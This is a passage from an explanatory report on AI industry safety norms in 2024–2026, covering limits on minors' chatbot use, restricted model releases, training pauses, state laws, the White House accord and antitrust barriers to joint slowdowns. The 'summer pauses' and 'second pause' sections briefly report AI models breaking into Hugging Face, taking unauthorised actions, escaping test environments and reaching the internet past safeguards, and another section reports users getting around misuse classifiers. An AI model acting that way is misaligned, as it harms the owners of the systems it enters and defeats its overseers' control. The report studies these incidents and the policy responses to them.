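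Smaller services responded less consistently. When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned several of them about how they protected children, Nomi and Chai made or planned changes, Nomi to its age checks and Chai to who could chat for free. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Teenagers who lose access to one chatbot may also move to a less safe one. The Verge reported that Character.AI's earlier limits had led some to do this.

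State laws have begun to turn these policies into requirements. In September 2026 California passed a law named after Adam Raine that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). California also requires independent audits. A month later New York banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can ask a court to shut a chatbot down. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum warned that some terms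 are vague, which makes it hard to distinguish ordinary friendliness from illegal behaviour.

A company that has tightened first, even under pressure, has a reason to want the stricter rule to apply to everyone. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls and age checks when it supported the California law, which makes rivals pay for similar protections. Meta has also tried to get rivals to bear similar costs. In August 2026 it reached an agreement about teenagers with 51 attorneys general, and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join.

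### Which features go with a lasting change

The three cases contain four separate norms, because Meta's use of face recognition has a different history from sales to the police:

| Norm | Suppliers | Visible victims | Liability | Cost of complying | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facial recognition for American police | A few large companies and many specialists | Yes | Limited | Low for large companies, high for specialists | At Amazon, past its original one-year term; specialists never joined |
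| No face recognition at Meta | One | Few | Over $2 billion in settlements | Low in 2021, higher with glasses | Partly; Meta brought it back for narrower uses in 2024, and by June 2026 had built but not launched software for its glasses |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | A few closed developers and many open ones | None | Limited in mid-2025 | Moderate | Yes, among closed developers |
| Limits on minors' use of companions | A few large companies and many small ones | Yes | Lawsuits, then state laws | About 10% of users at Character.AI | Yes so far, though Meta calls its pause temporary |

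The tighter norms lasted most consistently when they cost companies little to keep. Amazon could do without police customers, and Anthropic could run its filters with moderately more computing power. Meta's rule came under strain when face recognition became a way to sell glasses. The cost of keeping a norm depends on what a company could earn by breaking it, so it may rise within a few years.

Visible victims seem to matter more for starting a change than for keeping it. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers within weeks of the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, but the biological safeguards have lasted without any comparable event behind them. Public attention also fades, as Meta assumed in its document. Lawsuits and laws can sustain pressure for longer, but Meta did not give up face recognition for good even after $2 billion in settlements. Those payments were for past conduct,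 and a company may decide that a new product is worth a similar risk.

Having few suppliers helps a norm hold only if customers cannot easily go elsewhere. Three large companies could all stop selling facial recognition to the police without ever meeting, but they could not stop Clearview from selling it. Open-weight models and small companion services create the same problem for norms on biological misuse and minors. The large companies' restraint still has some value, because many people will use whatever is built into a product they already have rather than look for an alternative.

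Four norms are too few to separate these influences, especially as lawsuits usually involve visible victims. Meta's AI characters may soon provide a better test. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and if Meta then restores teenagers' access, the law will bar its new characters from claiming feelings or a real relationship with a child there. Other states may still allow such claims, so Meta will have to decide whether to apply the same limits in those states.

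## Restricted release and pauses in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to withhold whole models from the public and to pause training for short periods. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, and in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Both companies paused some training over the summer, and at the end of November Anthropic put off training its next model. The companies may have influenced each other, but accidents with their own models better explain the summer pauses. Neither company's restraint kept the other from releasing stronger models.

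### Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could do the work of an advanced security researcher almost by itself. Opus 4.6, the company's previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. It could also write the code to exploit them. In Anthropic's tests, it reproduced a flaw and created a working attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that would give a hacker complete control of a machine.

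More than 40 organisations received the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, joined a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Graham expected other companies to release comparable models in 6 to 18 months, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 ended the defenders' head start in less than five months.

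Anthropic probably gave up less by limiting the release than it seemed. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to put this version on general sale, and that a smaller group of early users had given "overwhelmingly clear" feedback before it decided to limit the launch. Anthropic also wanted to offer models this strong to everyone eventually. It planned to test new safeguards first on its weaker Opus models, where a failure would do less harm. The plan resembled the staged release of GPT-2, but had no timetable.

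### OpenAI's access rules

The same Axios article reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. That programme predated Project Glasswing, so OpenAI cannot have copied the idea of vetting security customers from Anthropic. It may have copied the decision to restrict a whole model to such a programme, though it was evidently considering this before Anthropic's announcement.

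Within weeks, OpenAI put another strong model, GPT-5.5, on general sale. O'Reilly (2026) contrasted the two companies' decisions and quoted a description of GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". OpenAI could argue that its safeguards made a general release safe enough, but the public had only its word that they worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AISI had been unable to properly test the final version of those safeguards. OpenAI was also under no obligation to act on AISI's findings.

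OpenAI's restrictions have generally been much shorter than Anthropic's:

| Model | First users in 2026 | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | More than 40 organisations, April | Not planned for this version; Fable 5 followed after about two months |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Outside testers, for two to three weeks | By early May |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, June | Fable 5 is the public counterpart |
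| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Anyone, by August | Immediate, with open weights |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A few organisations, 3 September | Planned within days for all paying users |

A few days are enough to catch an obvious fault, but a company that has just learned of thousands of flaws in its software needs longer to fix them. So although OpenAI restricted its release as Anthropic had, it didn't give defenders much of a head start.

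### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocked high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Classifiers, AI models like those that check ChatGPT Agent's conversations about biology, flag the requests to block, and Fable 5 answers the rest with its full ability. Vetted users of Mythos 5 can get some of the blocked answers. Anthropic could therefore sell nearly all of the model's abilities to the public while choosing who could use the most dangerous ones.

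Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Someone who wants a list of the flaws in a piece of code may have written it, or may be planning to break into a company that uses it. A strict classifier will therefore block many legitimate requests, but loosening it will help some attackers.

*Uncle Sam Pulls Anthropic's Plug* (2026) reported that the US government made Anthropic disable both models for all customers worldwide three days after the launch. The White House had already blocked an expansion of access to Mythos Preview that spring. This time users had found a way around the classifiers, and the Trump administration said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had closed off the workaround. The newsletter *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the shutdown, argued that no such fix was possible, because a model that writes secure code well necessarily understands how to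 attack insecure code. In its view, Anthropic could either let similar requests through or make Fable 5 worse at programming overall.

By November the public could again use a Fable model, but the shutdown shows how quickly a government can undo a general release if the model runs only on its developer's servers. No government could have done the same to an open-weight model like GLM-5.3. Fable 5 went offline even though it led every major benchmark and a rival's weaker model remained on sale. It had been available for only three days, so users had little time to come to depend on it.

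### The Pacing the Frontier letter

According to The Next Web, Anthropic published a paper on 5 June calling for the leading companies to slow down together, but did not offer to pause alone. In July employees made a similar call in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,134, while other reports give more than 1,200.

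"Pacing" has since become the companies' preferred word. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as adjusting the speed of development, so that companies go faster when security is keeping up and slower when it is not, whereas a pause stops development and then restarts it. He supports working out how to do this, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures, since people who would disagree about any particular mechanism could agree that the speed should be a choice.

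### The summer pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test without its usual cyber safeguards. Models from Google and Meta also escaped from test environments that summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

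OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It was also slowing the development and release of new models, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons, both concerning the company's own models: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

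Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal such a pause, referring to the order of the announcements. If Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks by the start of September, it probably began at about the same time as OpenAI's or earlier.

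Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned security tasks to researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Tying the end of a pause to results is better than choosing a date, though Anthropic both wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them.

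### OpenAI's second pause and its next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said progress would still seem fast.

OpenAI paused again that month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It stopped both training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause was broader than the one in August but lasted only 11 days. OpenAI later wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. The company gave no figure, and outsiders cannot easily estimate the loss.

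The changes that followed the pause may matter more than the pause itself, because they remain in place while training runs normally and so are more likely to lead to a lasting change in norms. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also begun to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

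In mid-November, about six weeks after training resumed, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the general public. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI had paused training to fix its containment, and once it was satisfied with the fix, it had no stated reason to hold the next model back. Anthropic's closest competitor was therefore launching again just as Anthropic was preparing to delay.

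### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described several restrictions that are easy to confuse:

| Restriction | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation of models, originally due in November | January at the earliest |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
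| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

News reports often merged the training delay and the release pause. The training delay lasts at least six weeks and applies to a model that does not exist yet. The release pause has no fixed end and had already begun by 30 November, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases and postponed some launches. Neither restriction affects models that customers already use.

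Anthropic delayed training to better protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the company was not satisfied by January. But the company continued smaller-scale research, which he expected to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

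Anthropic paused the release because it had found that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in Amodei's words, quoted by Johnson. A way around the classifiers had also led to the June shutdown, so Anthropic was still having trouble with the same kind of safeguard more than five months later. Separately, it had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

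The 14-day wait is meant to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei called it an experiment and acknowledged that it was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

He also announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the first group would stay there indefinitely, while the engineers Anthropic moved in the summer could return once they had met their criteria. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working inside the company, with roughly the same access as employees.

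### OpenAI's proposals of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Constantin explained.

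OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". The score takes little compute to calculate and does not depend on whether the model cooperates with a test. But companies could compare scores only if they all used the same text and none of their models had seen it in training. A model's ability to cause harm also depends on its later training and the tools it can use, which perplexity does not measure.

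Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They announced no new delay. Their post was more than a hurried answer to Amodei, since OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using perplexity the week before and Altman had just taken his staff through three ideas for pacing, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article doubted that all the leading developers would agree on one of them. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. A company in an assurance game would reason this way, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same argument and then break the rules.

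### How much time the delays gain

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, if Anthropic makes up none of the time.

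Measured by how much longer the world has to prepare for dangerous AI, the delay looks far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI may progress. He estimated the effects of three measures:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
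|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the third measure, Anthropic's six-week training delay, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay. A company that spends the six weeks finding better training methods will start training in January with a better plan than it had in November. The waiting period has more effect because it repeats with each new model and slows research itself. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them consistently as AI takes over more of the research.

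The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before losing the ability to stop them, and that nobody would make progress during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He meant these assumptions to be generous, but still found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

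Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic wants a 60-day wait but will not adopt one unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company which might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Others think that a company that stopped alone would only give the lead to less careful developers. Lifland wants research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China, and thinks it should resume slowly if the negotiations fail.

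A 14-day wait does a company little harm, so a rival could copy it without much risk, and companies could lengthen it later. Lifland sees some value in it as practice, but adopting it doesn't show that a company would keep to a wait long enough to hurt its business.

### Whether other developers followed

No other leading developer appears to have announced a matching delay in the first five days after Anthropic's announcement, though that is too short a time to judge its influence. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Google was openly promoting the same use of AI that Anthropic wants to slow down, though it could still adopt a waiting period of its own.

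xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers had given no public sign of joining either. Chinese companies are the hardest to include, because they publish many of their models as open weights. They could agree to wait before using a new model in their own research, but could not impose the wait on everyone who had downloaded it. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, was sceptical that a pause could work for them, according to The Executive Brief. He suggested a narrower agreement to slow public releases while development went on. That would be easier to check, but it would not have prevented the accidents of the summer, which involved models in tests.

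### Example, accidents or marketing

According to Amodei's Race to the Top theory, Anthropic's restraint sets an example that rivals will come to match. The year's events give this some support. Anthropic was the first to restrict a release, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving some models to selected partners first. But OpenAI planned Trusted Access for Cyber before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents.

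Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives more weight than Amodei does to the drawback that a leading company also speeds up its rivals. He suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in, which could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. That would make the mechanism stronger than it should be, at least until the other companies noticed.

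Accidents convincingly explain the pauses between July and October, each of which came soon after a specific failure that the company gave as its reason. They explain the November delay less well, because Amodei ruled out an incident. The speed of research is a more likely cause. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, Ortutay reported. Anthropic had also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But since the February revision, its safety framework had not committed it to pause while close competitors were careless. The November delay was therefore largely voluntary, and Anthropic can choose to end it.

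Sceptics see such moves as marketing. In June, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* pointed out that Anthropic had raised money, filed to sell shares to the public and only then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to build. The November announcement came 11 days after the sale, which raised $81 billion. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, 28% above the offer price.

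The rise does not show that Anthropic delayed training to please investors. Anthropic had already received the proceeds of the sale, and if it had only wanted a higher price for its shares, it would have made the announcement before the sale. Investors may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend, reported by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed the breakthrough, and some experts doubted it. Other investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

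Whatever its cause, the rise weakens the common argument that shareholders will punish a company for slowing down. Anthropic was also in a better position to delay than most companies, since it had the highest-ranked public model and $81 billion from the sale. OpenAI, in second place, would take a greater risk if it did the same.

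## Law and agreements between companies as ways to hold a stricter norm, 2023 to 2026

If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI can use the time to catch up. A law that slowed both companies would solve this problem, and an agreement between them might too. No American or European law yet slows both. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but a company can weaken its framework if it explains the change. An agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued four companies for allegedly making such an agreement.

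### What a legal minimum changes

In Askell and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, carelessness earned a company 5 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one, more than care earned in either case. Suppose a law now fines careless companies 3. Its effect depends on how often they have to pay:

| Chance of paying the fine | Carelessness earns, if the rival is careful (care earns 4) | Carelessness earns, if the rival is careless (care earns 0) | Best choice |
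|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | −1 | Care, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 | The same as the rival |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.7 | Carelessness, whatever the rival does |

If the fine is certain, a company no longer has to guess what its rivals will do. If the chance of a fine is 50%, the companies are in an assurance game, and each should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. At 10%, the law doesn't affect their choices.

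A law can also bind the least careful company, which may never sign a voluntary promise. In the earlier illustration, firm E loosened its rules and the other four followed. A law that stopped E would have kept all five strict. If all five had already loosened their rules, a law could make them return to the stricter ones together, so firm A would not have to risk doing so early.

Governments have tried several ways of setting a minimum since 2023:

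| Instrument | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | No official monitoring |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | 12 of 20 signatories had published a framework by November 2025 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Binding law; companies choose whether to sign the code | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding law | In force since January 2026 |
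| New York's RAISE Act | Binding law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues scored each company on published evidence that it had kept them. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so actual compliance was probably better. But the White House had created no way to check, so the public could rely only on what the companies chose to publish.

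The Seoul commitments went further on paper. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20, but by November 2025 eight had not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published only related documents. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which had weak safeguards, within the following year.

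Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2026 it dropped its own promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is arguable because each company sets its own thresholds, and no court or regulator was responsible for deciding.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's framework legally binding. The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

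Companies still write the rules they have to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had violated a promise to consider something. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, so a law could require much more without going beyond what developers have already tried.

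SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Anthropic published long explanations of its February revision, so a rule like this would not have prevented the change.

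A duty to explain changes can still make it riskier to leave them unexplained. Anthropic did not mention the new competitor clause in its October 2024 changelog. A company that added such a clause to its legal framework today without explaining it might be breaking the law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a competitor clause, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators to cover SB 53 and the European code, has no equivalent. The second document rules out deploying a model if its remaining risk is above "acceptable levels". OpenAI therefore could not justify a release in California by a rival's carelessness alone, although it decides for itself which risks are acceptable. The document also keeps OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons. OpenAI would probably have to publish its reasons if it replaced that baseline with a rival's latest model.

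### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

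The amendments to the RAISE Act brought New York's law closer to California's, partly by weakening it. They cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The first state to act can therefore set a level that the next state lowers its own law to match. But New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the department could tighten the requirements without new legislation.

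### The European code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. They can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, whereas California mostly lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026, a year after the duties began.

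As Williams and colleagues noted, the code seems to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to protect its weights. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But the required security then depends partly on what the least cautious developers have published. A closed model that needed strong protection in January might need less by June because someone had released a better open one.

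It is less clear whether a company can use the same argument to weaken its filters or its refusal training. The code allows some safety comparisons, and OpenAI's framework cites one of them. OpenAI does not plan to update its report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. A company can easily compare a model with its own earlier ones, but it would know much less about a competitor's. Showing that a rival is equally careless would not by itself make the risk acceptable.

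### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) printed most of the text, which asks for four layers of control:

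1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

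The last three layers address a weakness in current practice. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received those warnings directly might have acted on them.

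None of the four layers limits what a company may train or release. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The 2023 promises support Amodei's view, since they also lacked an official check and the companies kept them unevenly.

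The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could be useful, but competitors have to be careful about what they agree to.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a plan in which companies tell one another when a model fails a safety test, and all stop developing such models until they have adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful kind of cooperation on safety. But competitors would also be agreeing to produce less, which is one of the classic offences under the Act.

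Courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing how much they help competition against how much they harm it. Neither test easily accounts for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work.

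Antitrust law applies to agreements, so a company can slow down alone. Felstead uses the example of OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but assisting would presumably need the rival's consent. Anthropic's training delay in November was also its own decision. Its promise to delay a highly capable model if all its competitors have strong safety measures is a less clear case, because it resembles an open offer to them. Antitrust law gives companies a reason to avoid such conditional promises, even though game theory supports making them.

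### The subscribers' lawsuit and the proposed waiver

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes xAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers would have to show more than similar statements by executives at about the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the suit was filed, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow down.

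Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because an antitrust plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times the loss. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, and Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a waiver, but only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. A joint pause would carry much more legal risk than sharing test results.

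Felstead suggests several remedies, including amending a law that encourages joint research. That law requires courts to weigh a project's benefits and lets successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. It excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could permit those that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered AI ability. Felstead would require any such pause to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

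The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could shelter companies that want to protect their profits, and other industries would probably ask for one too.

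But guidance mainly tells companies what the agencies will do, and subscribers, not an agency, brought the September lawsuit. Guidance may be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests, but a company considering a joint pause of several months would be safer with an Act of Congress. Competitors are also generally free to lobby together for a law that would limit them all, so companies that want a slowdown can lawfully pursue one that way.

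### What Amodei and OpenAI want from lawmakers

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in his November essay. Existing rules cover the first fairly well and the last not at all:

| Principle | Nearest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act |
| Testing and auditing | Outside auditors under the White House Accord, which is voluntary |
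| Evaluators who work inside companies | Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR and others |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people | Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier of AI | None |

Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. The accord's wording is weaker because it calls for independent assessments without specifying that evaluators should have the same access as employees. Amodei's last two principles would do most to remove the advantage of going first, since they would also slow a company's rivals. They would also need a regulator who could see what companies do with unreleased models, and California's transparency reports come too late for that because they are due when a model launches.

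OpenAI also prefers governments to set the rules, so that a careful company does not fall behind. It supported California's law on teenagers and chatbots, but Alex Bores, the New York legislator, has accused it of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. A company can sincerely want limits that apply to all companies and still oppose a particular rule that would soon cost it money.

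### Incumbents, outsiders and a federal ceiling

Rules can protect the companies that are already ahead, because a large developer can easily afford lawyers and auditors and a start-up may not be able to. California and New York therefore reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a young company with little revenue could release a very dangerous model and escape those duties. A limit on the pace of development might also preserve the companies' current ranking. Anthropic, which has the highest-ranked public model, has more to gain from this than a company trying to overtake it, though that does not make its safety argument wrong.

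Foreign developers are harder to include. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it could in principle cover a Chinese company's service there. It could do little about weights a New Yorker has already downloaded. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei nonetheless credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China.

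If firm E in the illustration is abroad, a law can still hold the other four to the stricter norm. But they would lose customers to E and might ask their government to relax the law. Competition would then put pressure on legislators instead of each company's safety team. Bessent's argument that the Chinese would not pause is already an example.

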